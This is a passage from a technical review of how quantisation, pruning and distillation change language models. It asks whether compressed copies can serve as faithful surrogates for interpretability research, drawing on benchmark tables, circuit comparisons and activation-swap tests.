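The sample text for pruning is usually general web pages. Von Rad and colleagues instead used mathematics and science questions from the training sets of the benchmarks they used. Llama pruned with SparseGPT then scored 55.0 per cent on school mathematics, up from 36.9, and 56.9 on MMLU, up from 48.3. Some of pruning's poor performance on reasoning therefore comes from a mismatch between the sample text and the test.

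The same change of sample text did little to help quantisation and sometimes did harm. With the new sample, the 4-bit copy of Qwen scored 54.7 per cent on a common-sense test, down from 79.6. Anyone making a surrogate for one behaviour should probably choose sample text that suits that behaviour, particularly if they plan to prune.

A copy's score on ordinary tasks also did not predict how safely it behaved. Across 17 combinations of method and model, the correlation between overall performance and safety was −0.04. GPTQ kept nearly all of Llama's knowledge but only 84 per cent of its safety score, which covers behaviour such as refusing harmful requests. Some scores rose, and Low-Rank Clone reached 124 per cent of the original's fairness score. A surrogate that is fairer than the original has also failed to reproduce it, even if an engineer might welcome the change.

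### Equal compression

Laborde and colleagues compared SparseGPT, GPTQ and mixtures of the two at the same compression rates, without repairing the compressed copies. The table gives each copy's average score on three difficult tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.

| Compression | Copy | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 0% | Original | 38.5 | 33.7 |
| 50% | 8 bits | 38.7 | 33.6 |
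| 50% | Half the weights removed | 21.3 | 23.6 |
| 75% | 4 bits | 28.5 | 31.5 |
| 75% | Half removed, 8 bits | 21.3 | 23.5 |
| 75% | Three-quarters removed | 7.2 | 10.9 |
| 81% | A quarter removed, 4 bits | 31.5 | 30.2 |
| 81% | 3 bits | 23.1 | 24.2 |
| 87.5% | A third removed, 3 bits | 20.9 | 21.8 |
| 87.5% | 2 bits | 0.6 | 5.8 |

At 50 and 75 per cent compression, quantisation alone preserves behaviour best by a wide margin. Beyond that, removing some weights and quantising the rest works better than quantising all of them more coarsely. At 81 per cent, this combination kept about 20 percentage points more of the original model's score than 3-bit quantisation did.

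Llama's 4-bit mathematics score of 0.2 per cent in the table is probably an error. Its 3-bit copy scored 4.2 per cent, and another 4-bit format scored 16.8 per cent. With that format, the average is 35.2, and pruning a quarter of the weights no longer appears to improve a 4-bit model.

The advantage of mixing also shrinks when we include the space needed to record where the zeros are. Storing three-quarters of the weights at 4 bits takes 3 bits per original weight, but a map of the zeros can add as much as 1 bit. The mixture can then take as much space as plain 4-bit quantisation, which scored slightly higher on Mistral. Laborde and colleagues also tried regular patterns of zeros, such as one zero in every block of four weights, which need a map of only half a bit per weight. With 4-bit rounding, this pattern scored 26.7 on Llama and 27.4 on Mistral, still ahead of 3-bit rounding.

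They also ran GPTQ on all the weights after pruning, including the zeros, so its adjustments may have made some of the deleted weights nonzero again. They argue that the effect is small when pruning is light. A simpler 4-bit format, which rounds each weight separately, gave 33.5 on Llama and 32.0 on Mistral after the same pruning, so the mixture's lead over 3 bits does not depend on GPTQ restoring deleted weights.

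### Rounding and pruning in different orders

Nema, Kadiyala and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Compression Technique Interactions in Small Language Models*, tested every combination of three levels of precision, three levels of pruning, and repair or no repair. They applied each combination to four models of 2.7 to 7 billion weights, making 72 copies. They pruned by magnitude and repaired by training small low-rank corrections to some of the attention matrices for 200 steps.

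Rounding alone lowered average accuracy on four standard tests by less than 0.5 per cent at 8 bits and by 1 to 2.6 per cent at 4 bits. Pruning did worse, even with repair. In the three models that allow the comparison, removing 30 per cent of the weights and then repairing the copy lowered accuracy by 3.1 to 4.5 per cent, while rounding to 4 bits without repair lowered it by 1.1 to 2.6 per cent.

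All 16 copies that were rounded to 4 bits and then pruned collapsed, with or without repair. When Nema and colleagues pruned first and rounded afterwards, the same combinations worked, with an average perplexity of about 21.

They explain the collapse by saying that 4-bit weights hold too little information to survive pruning. That can't be the whole explanation, because the copies that worked had just as many zeros and just as few bits. The cause may be how the software prunes weights it has already packed into 4-bit codes. The 8-bit results are also puzzling. After losing half their weights, the 8-bit copies had perplexities of 22 to 31, compared with 56 to 1,108 for 16-bit models that lost the same share. Rounding can't add information, so pruning probably removed different weights in the two cases.

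Repair made a large difference to the 16-bit models. Removing half of Qwen2.5 7B's weights raised its perplexity from 11.8 to 920.6, and about two minutes of training brought it down to 24.3, still about twice the original's. Training the copy to match the original's outputs worked no better overall than ordinary training on text. But Nema and colleagues judged this by perplexity, and matching outputs might still bring the copy's individual answers closer to the original's.

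### Compressed models as agents

An agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps, for example by searching a database and acting on what it finds. Dong, Tang and colleagues tested compressed models as agents in *Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?* (2025). At 4 bits, scores fell by 1 to 3 per cent on planning workflows and using tools, but by 10 to 15 per cent on more realistic tasks, such as running simulated science experiments and playing text adventures.

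Small losses at each step could produce a gap of this size. If a surrogate succeeds 99 per cent as often as the original at each step, it will finish a ten-step task about 90 per cent as often. A surrogate that matches the original on single questions may therefore behave differently from it over a long task.

Quantisation generally preserved tool use better than pruning, although Wanda came close when it could remove weights anywhere. Only AWQ and Wanda kept acceptable scores on the realistic tasks. Quantised and pruned models both did worse when answering in JSON, a strict data format, than in plain text.

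Dong and colleagues also measured agreement with the original, but only for quantised models. They compared how each quantised model and its original ranked the most likely next tokens, and found that the rankings matched less well for the top three tokens than for the top ten.

They also report very poor results for models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. We can learn little from these results about distillation as compression, because the 7-billion-weight student is as large as the Qwen model it started from and learned from a different teacher.

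### Whether size protects a model

Larger models usually withstand compression better. In tests by von Rad and colleagues on the Qwen3 family, the 0.6-billion-weight model kept only 12 per cent of its school mathematics score after compression with Wanda, while the 14-billion-weight model kept 88 per cent. With 4-bit GPTQ, they kept 83 and 97 per cent. Dong and colleagues found that 4-bit rounding reduced a 3-billion-weight model's score on two agent tasks by up to half, but did not reduce a 32-billion-weight model's score. But SparseGPT cut the largest Qwen3 model's mathematics score from 71.7 to 0.8 per cent, while Wanda left that score intact.

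Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. They used prompts like the one about Mary, John and the drink, and six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion weights. They switched off the attention heads that retrieve the right name, then compared what those heads had contributed with what the output lost:

loss at the output = contribution removed − compensation by the rest of the network

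Compensation comes mainly from two sources. Some heads normally lower the score of the name the network is about to predict, and they lower it less when the signal for that name weakens. Other heads and MLPs also change their contributions, usually in favour of the correct name.

Gupta and colleagues compared the models at the point where the switched-off heads had contributed 0.5 to the right name's lead in score over the wrong one. The smallest model made up for the whole loss and its lead grew by 0.05, while the largest model's lead fell by 0.38. One reason is that the smallest model had more suppression to release, about 25 per cent of its normal lead, compared with 5 per cent in the largest. When the researchers rounded the retrieval heads to 4 bits instead of switching them off, the share of the damage that reached the output rose from 55 per cent in the smallest model to 91 per cent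 in the largest, with some variation in between.

Both sets of results can be true, because the final loss depends on how much damage compression does and how much of that damage the network compensates for. Gupta and colleagues held the damage roughly constant, but in ordinary use the same method may damage a larger model less. For example, if rounding removes 1.0 from a small model's lead and 55 per cent of that damage remains after compensation, the loss is 0.55. If rounding removes 0.4 from a large model's lead and 91 per cent remains, the loss is 0.36. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments on two of the Pythia models, 4-bit rounding never reached the intended damage of 0.5, however many retrieval heads were rounded.

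The paper's subtitle, about why compression hurts more as models grow, therefore goes beyond its evidence. The experiment covers one narrow task and leaves the suppressing heads intact, whereas real compression would damage them too. The result is still a reason not to assume that a compression method that works on a small model will work equally well on a large one.

### Behaviour kept and parts removed

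The next table shows these losses alongside how much each method leaves to explain. The percentages come from von Rad and colleagues' tests of Llama 3.1 8B, unless the cell names another model. "No match" means none of these studies gives a like-for-like figure.

| Method | What it removes | Knowledge lost | Reasoning lost | Repair | Fall in the number of parts |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Quantisation | Three-quarters of the bits | Under 1% | 13–19% | Not needed | None |
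| Pruning single weights | Half the weights | 14–16% | 52–60% | None here, but it helps | Half the connections, no neurons or heads |
| Reducing width | About half the weights | 5% | 39% | Long retraining | Around 30% of neurons and channels |
| Removing layers | Half the layers | 8% | 53% | Long retraining | Half the layers, heads and neurons |
| Removing attention heads | Chosen heads | No match | No match | Needed in the one test | In proportion to the heads removed |
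| Lowering rank | Directions in each matrix | No match | No match | Often helps | Fewer directions, no neurons or heads |
| Distilling a student | 43% of the weights (Qwen) | 8% (Qwen) | 43% (Qwen) | Training is the method | Depends on the student's design |

The 30 per cent figure for width is an estimate. The number of weights in an MLP is proportional to the number of channels times the number of neurons, so cutting each by about 29 per cent halves the number of weights. Removing layers takes out more parts to remove the same number of weights.

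There is no matched comparison for attention heads because Nema and colleagues could remove them from only one of their models. Removing 30 per cent of that model's heads without repair gave a perplexity of 4,775, compared with about 50 for removing 30 per cent of its weights individually. Low-Rank Clone combines compression with distillation, so its results don't show the effect of simply lowering the rank of a trained matrix. The perplexities for SVD-LLM and Wanda on LLaMA 7B come from separate experiments.

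Quantisation keeps behaviour best and leaves every neuron, head and layer in place. The quantised model takes fewer resources to run and study, but a researcher who wants fewer parts to explain has to give up some fidelity, and how much depends on the behaviour. The shallower Minitron copy has half of Llama's layers and nearly the same MMLU score, so it might be worth testing as a surrogate for studying how Llama answers factual questions in English. It would be a poor choice for studying arithmetic, since it fails most of the school mathematics problems that Llama can solve.

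## Does a copy that gives the same answers compute them in the same way?

Researchers can measure how much accuracy a copy has lost and work around it, for instance by not studying arithmetic in a copy that has become worse at it. A copy that computes its answers differently from the original is a more serious problem, because a correct explanation of the copy can then be false of the original, and the difference may not appear in the outputs.

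### Two networks that agree on every input

Hassibi and Stork tested pruning on the "exclusive or" function, which takes two inputs, a and b, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. A network needs only two hidden neurons to compute it, and can use them in more than one way.

In network A, neuron p switches on if at least one of the inputs a and b is 1, and neuron q switches on if both are. The network outputs 1 if p is on and q is off. In network B, neuron r switches on if only a is 1, and neuron s switches on if only b is. The network outputs 1 if either neuron is on.

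| a | b | p | q | r | s | Output of both networks |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The table covers every possible input, so comparing outputs cannot distinguish the networks. But switching off a neuron can affect them differently. When both inputs are 1, switching off q makes network A give the wrong answer. In network B, neither neuron is on for that input, so switching off either one leaves the answer correct. Someone who studied B to learn about A would therefore predict the wrong result.

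A compressed copy usually starts from the original's weights, so unless it is retrained for a long time, it is less likely than a network trained from scratch to use an unrelated method.

### Many explanations of one network

Many explanations can fit even a single network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the usual tests in mechanistic interpretability single out one explanation of a network's behaviour, a property they call *identifiability*. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive or. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit.

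When run on their own, with the rest of the network removed, 85 of the circuits always gave the right answer. Each of these is in effect a pruned copy with perfect behavioural fidelity. Two researchers who pruned this network could end up with different copies, and they could not tell from the outputs which copy works more like the whole network.

Méloux and colleagues then tried to label the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND or OR, and their activations as on or off. A set of labels passed if applying each neuron's gate to the on/off values of its inputs always gave the neuron's own on/off value. An average of 536 sets passed for each circuit, or about 45,500 in total. There are so many partly because activations can take more than two values. For example, if a neuron adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, its activation is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron is an AND gate if only 2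 counts as on, but an OR gate if 1 counts too.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two formulas for exclusive or (XOR) and looking for neurons that could carry out their steps. Both formulas fitted perfectly, and there were 159 ways to map them onto the network.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had just one. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, but the effect levelled off after four functions. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

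A language model has to do many things with the same weights, so it may have less freedom in how it does each one than these toy networks do. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear in large models, but say that someone has to demonstrate this. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports that its search chose very similar sets of attention heads in Llama 3.2 1B from five random starting points. This shows that the search is stable, but it might find the same circuit each time even if many others would work.

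Researchers may not need a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic view, on which an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict and control the network. This view suggests testing whether changing part of the copy predicts the effect of changing the corresponding part of the original.

### Swapping activations

To run this test, a researcher matches a part of the copy with a part of the original and chooses two inputs, called the base and the source. Both networks process the source, and the researcher records the activations of the matched parts. Both networks then process the base, but with the recorded activations in place of the usual ones. If the matched parts do the same job, the outputs should change in the same way. Repeating this for many pairs of inputs gives

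agreement = share of pairs for which both networks give the same output after the swap

For language models, researchers can compare the two sets of output probabilities instead, using KL divergence.

Suppose the researcher matches q in network A with r in network B. The base is (1, 1), for which both networks output 0, and the source is (0, 0). In network A, q is on for the base and off for the source, so the swap switches it off. Neuron p stays on, and the output changes to 1. In network B, r is off for both inputs, so the swap has no effect and the output stays 0. The outputs now differ, which shows that q and r do different jobs.

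The four inputs give 12 pairs of a base input and a different source input. The two networks agree after 6 of the 12 swaps, and the same is true for every other way of matching one neuron in A with one in B. A copy of A with its neurons reordered would agree with A after all 12 if the neurons were matched correctly.

The researcher should swap only part of the network. If they swap both hidden neurons at once, each network gives its answer to the source, so A and B agree on all 12 pairs. The same happens in a transformer if they swap the whole residual stream at every position. Any two networks that give the same answers will pass that test.

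Disagreement after a swap may only mean that the researcher matched the wrong parts. Perfect agreement doesn't prove that an explanation is unique. Méloux and colleagues found 159 mappings, and all of them passed a swap test between the formula and the network.

### Using the original's SAE on a pruned copy

Most evidence about compressed language models comes from comparing activations, which is easier than matching parts and swapping them. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* found that the original model's SAEs work well on copies with half their weights pruned by Wanda. It also compared these SAEs with new ones trained on the copies. The table gives results for layer 12 of Gemma. The match to the copy's outputs is 1 if the copy's predictions stay the same when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the copy's activations.

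| Activations and SAE | Variation explained | Match to the copy's outputs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attention output, original's SAE | 80.2% | 0.852 |
| Attention output, new SAE | 85.9% | 0.824 |
| Residual stream, original's SAE | 86.7% | 0.989 |
| Residual stream, new SAE | 88.3% | 0.978 |

The original's SAEs reconstructed the copy's activations slightly less accurately than the new ones but preserved the copy's predictions slightly better. The results for the MLP are hard to compare. Before any SAE was added, the loss was 5.06 in the test of the original's SAE and 3.13 in the test of the new one, so the two tests must have differed in some other way.

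These results support applying an explanation of the original to the copy. A surrogate requires the reverse, applying an explanation of the copy to the original, which the researchers did not test. Suppose the original has 1,000 features and pruning leaves 900 of them. A dictionary made for the original covers every feature in the copy, but one made for the copy lacks 100 of the original's features and doesn't show which ones are missing. Two networks can also share a dictionary but connect its features in different ways.

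The study covers only pruning with Wanda and leaves quantised and low-rank copies for future work. The tests of rounded models described earlier also used an SAE from the original, so they have the same limitation.

### Pruned and quantised vision-language models

Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, compared two ways of compressing BLIP-VQA and LLaVA 1.5 7B, which answer questions about images. For each model, they made one copy by removing half the weights with Wanda and another by rounding the weights to 4 bits. They compressed only the parts that process the image and pass the result to the language model.

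To find the parts that mattered, they used 672 questions about colour or size, each with two images that call for different answers. They ran the model on the altered image, restored one part's activations from the original image, and measured how far this restored the original answer. They did the same for the compressed copies and compared how the parts ranked. The counts in the table follow from the overlap scores they report, and the last column is for the TextVQA test.

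| Copy | Top 25 parts still in the top 25 | Rank correlation among the top 25 | Bottom 25 parts still in the bottom 25 | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BLIP, 4 bits | 22 | 0.51 | 7 | 1.8 |
| BLIP, pruned | 21 | 0.69 | 18 | 5.8 |
| LLaVA, 4 bits | 22 | 0.47 | 5 | 2.3 |
| LLaVA, pruned | 22 | 0.76 | 15 | 5.9 |

Elluru and colleagues conclude that pruning mostly preserves the circuits, while quantisation makes the model rely on new ones. The second conclusion seems too strong. If a quantised copy depended heavily on new parts, they should appear among its 25 most important, but only about 3 of those 25 were new. The methods differ mostly in the parts that matter least, although quantisation also reordered the important ones more. The pruned copies kept rankings closer to the original's but lost more accuracy, so similar rankings do not guarantee similar answers.

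The researchers also trained a *crosscoder*, a type of SAE with a single list of features for two networks and a separate direction for each feature in each network. The pruned copies shared 98 per cent (BLIP) and 92 per cent (LLaVA) of their features with the originals, compared with 64 and 76 per cent for the quantised copies. But pruning seemed to rotate the shared features a long way. The average cosine similarity between a feature's two directions was 0.10 in BLIP and 0.47 in LLaVA after pruning, compared with 0.69 and 0.73 after quantisation.

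If the two directions in BLIP really are almost at right angles, a researcher who found the direction for "red" in the pruned BLIP and pushed the original's activations that way would barely change how strongly the original represented an object as red. But if pruning usually rotated features this much, the original Gemma's SAE would be unlikely to work so well on the pruned Gemma. The models differ, and the crosscoder results are also less reliable. Elluru and colleagues trained their crosscoders on about 470 examples, although each had at least 3,072 features to learn, and between 24 and 86 per cent of the features never became active.

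Most of the important parts in a copy were also important in the original, which gives some support for applying findings about a copy to the original. But the rankings don't show that those parts did the same job in both, and Elluru and colleagues did not use a copy to predict what an intervention would do to the original.

### How distillation rearranges a circuit

*Distilled Circuits* found that DistilGPT2 relies on fewer parts than GPT-2, and relies on them more heavily, when it continues a sequence of numbers. The student kept three kinds of attention head from GPT-2. The table shows how much switching off a head of each kind reduced the right number's lead in score over a wrong one.

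| What the head does | Fall in GPT-2 | Fall in DistilGPT2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Detects the numbers | 33% | 88% |
| Moves them to the final position | 42% | 73% |
| Attends to the last number to help find the next | 35% | 78% |

One MLP in the student resembled two in GPT-2, and the researchers think it combines their functions. Another GPT-2 MLP, which worked against the right answer by pushing the network towards repeating the last number, had no clear counterpart in the student. A researcher who studied only the student would have been right about the three kinds of head, but would have overestimated their importance by a factor of about two and missed this MLP.

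The researchers found the same heavier dependence in DistilBERT and in the Minitron copy of Llama 3.1 8B with half the layers. Across the three pairs, removing a part damaged the student 2.6 to 4 times as much as the teacher, on average. Some increase is expected, since a student with half as many layers has fewer parts to perform the computation.

They also propose a score for how similar two networks are inside. It matches each part of the teacher with the most similar part of the student, then calculates

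alignment = average of similarity × (1 − |importance in teacher − importance in student|)

where importance runs from 0 to 1. GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 scored 0.945 on the number sequences and 0.918 on the names task with Mary and John. The second score is suspiciously high. The paper's averages imply that the right name led by 3.16 in GPT-2, while in DistilGPT2 the wrong name led by 0.54. The score was therefore above 0.9 even though the student usually got the task wrong.

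The score can stay high even when the most important parts differ, because most parts matter very little in either network and so have similar importance in both. GPT-2 has 156 parts (attention heads and MLPs). If every match had a similarity of 0.95, and the ten most important parts lost all their importance in the student, the score would fall only from 0.95 to 0.89. GPT-2 and DistilBERT scored 0.765, even though DistilBERT is not GPT-2's student. Llama and Minitron had the highest scores, 0.978 on number sequences and 0.981 on factual questions, but for the same reason these are weak evidence that Minitron works like Llama.

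### Training a copy to be faithful

If compression doesn't reliably preserve the original's methods, researchers can try to train the copy to use them. *Causal Distillation for Language Models* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2021) trains the student to match the teacher's predictions after an activation swap. In one example, the base is "I ate some ___" and the source is "The water ___ solid". The teacher has six layers and the student three, and the student's second layer corresponds to the teacher's third and fourth. As both networks process the base, the method replaces the activations for "ate" at those layers with the ones for "water". The teacher then predicts "pizza" and the student "salad", so training adjusts the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

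In the main experiments, the teacher was a 12-layer BERT, and each swap affected about 30 per cent of the positions at one layer. Training with swaps lowered the perplexity of a six-layer student from 15.69 to 13.59, and that of a three-layer student from 29.51 to 24.85, compared with ordinary distillation on the same text. Wu and colleagues were trying to make better students and did not test whether an explanation of the student also held for the teacher. For making surrogates, their method has the advantage of needing only a rough match between layers and no known circuit.

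*Circuit Distillation*, which does need a known circuit, matches individual attention heads. For each student head, it chooses the teacher head with the smallest

distance = |student's accuracy without its head − teacher's accuracy without its head|

Two heads can match under this rule without doing the same thing. The rule also gives odd matches when the teacher is more accurate than the student. In one experiment, the student scored 72 per cent and the teacher 85 per cent. A student head whose removal made no difference would best match a teacher head whose removal lowered accuracy by 13 points, to 72 per cent.

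Training then minimises

task loss + λ × Σ (1 − CKA)

where the sum runs over the matched heads and λ sets how much the match is worth. CKA, or centred kernel alignment, measures whether two heads treat the same inputs as similar. If both respond in nearly the same way to "the keys are in Box C" and "the phone is in Box C", but differently to a sentence about Box A, that raises the CKA. Rotating or rescaling a head's activations doesn't affect it, so researchers can compare heads from networks of different sizes.

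The teacher was Llama 3 8B, with extra training for each task, and the students had 1 billion and 3 billion weights. Training the students changed only the heads in the circuit, which made up 11 to 15 per cent of the student's heads. One task was to say which object was in a particular box. The other was to say where a character in a story would believe an object was after someone moved it without the character seeing. The table shows the accuracy of the larger student.

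| Training | Objects in boxes | Beliefs |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 72% | 58% |
| Teacher's answers, all weights | 78% | 63% |
| Teacher's answers, circuit heads only | 77% | 62% |
| Answers and randomly matched heads | 63% | 49% |
| Answers and matched layers | 79% | 63% |
| Answers and matched heads | 82% | 65% |
| Teacher | 85% | 76% |

Training with random matches made the student worse than no training at all, so the matching rule is evidently useful despite its oddities. But higher accuracy doesn't show that the student had learned the teacher's method, so the researchers also examined the smaller student's heads as it tracked objects in new prompts. In the teacher, certain heads attend from the end of the prompt to the object in the right box. The student's matching heads gave that object 37 per cent of their attention before training, 44 per cent after training on answers alone, and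 56 per cent after training with the matching rule. The correlation between the importance of the student's heads and that of their matches in the teacher rose from 0.18 to 0.27 with answers alone and to 0.55 with the matching rule.

These two results are better evidence than the rise in CKA from 0.37 to 0.71, because training directly rewarded high CKA. With a correlation of 0.55, many heads still matter more in one network than in the other. The researchers also did not use the student to discover anything new about the teacher.

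*Circuit Condensation* (2026) comes closer to testing a copy's predictions about the original. It removes a model's least important connections in rounds, while training a small correction to keep the remaining circuit's outputs close to the original's. The paper reports that the trained circuit is better than an untrained circuit of the same size at predicting where the original will fail. This doesn't show how the original makes those mistakes. The circuit's outputs also differ considerably from the original's, with a median KL divergence of 0.215. In the earlier example, changing the probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.7 and 0.3 gave a divergence of 0.116.

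Gao and colleagues used the bridges they built to test the mechanism further. They used the surrogate to choose a change, then made that change in the original.

### What to check before making a claim about the original

Suppose a researcher finds the head in DistilGPT2 that attends to the last number in a sequence and wants to claim that GPT-2 has a similar one. The researcher should first compare the two networks' answers on the kind of input the claim covers, including less familiar ones, such as sequences with numbers written as words. Similar performance on general text isn't enough, as DistilGPT2's failure with names shows.

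The researcher then has to find the corresponding head in GPT-2 by comparing how the heads behave, since layer numbers do not carry over.

Before the test, the researcher should write down which answers they expect to change, in which direction and by how much. The direction matters because a part can survive compression but have the opposite effect, as the name movers did in one of Sumanathilaka and Faumi's pruned copies. The reversal was hard to detect from overall similarity, because that copy's activations still had an average cosine similarity of 0.86 with the original's. The size of an effect can also change. Switching off the head reduces the right number's lead by 78 per cent in DistilGPT2 but by 35 per cent in GPT-2.

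The next step is to swap the matched heads' activations between several pairs of inputs in both networks and see whether the outputs change similarly. The researcher should repeat the swaps with randomly chosen heads, and with an unrelated network that gives similar answers. Without these controls, a result can look more specific than it is. For example, Elluru and colleagues identified the 30 parts of a larger LLaVA model that seemed most important for refusing harmful requests. When they removed half the weights in those parts, the model properly refused 32.5 per cent of the requests, compared with 32.6 per cent when they did the same to randomly chosen parts.

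Finally, the researcher should look for anything in GPT-2 that the copy could not have revealed. One test is to ablate everything in GPT-2 except the parts that match the copy's circuit. If GPT-2 can no longer continue the sequence, it must also rely on other parts. Another test is to ablate only the matching parts. If GPT-2 can still continue the sequence, it probably has backups, as it does when predicting names, where other heads take over if the main name movers fail. After either result, the researcher can say that GPT-2 has a head like the one in DistilGPT2, but not that the copy's circuit fully explains how GPT-2 continues a sequence.
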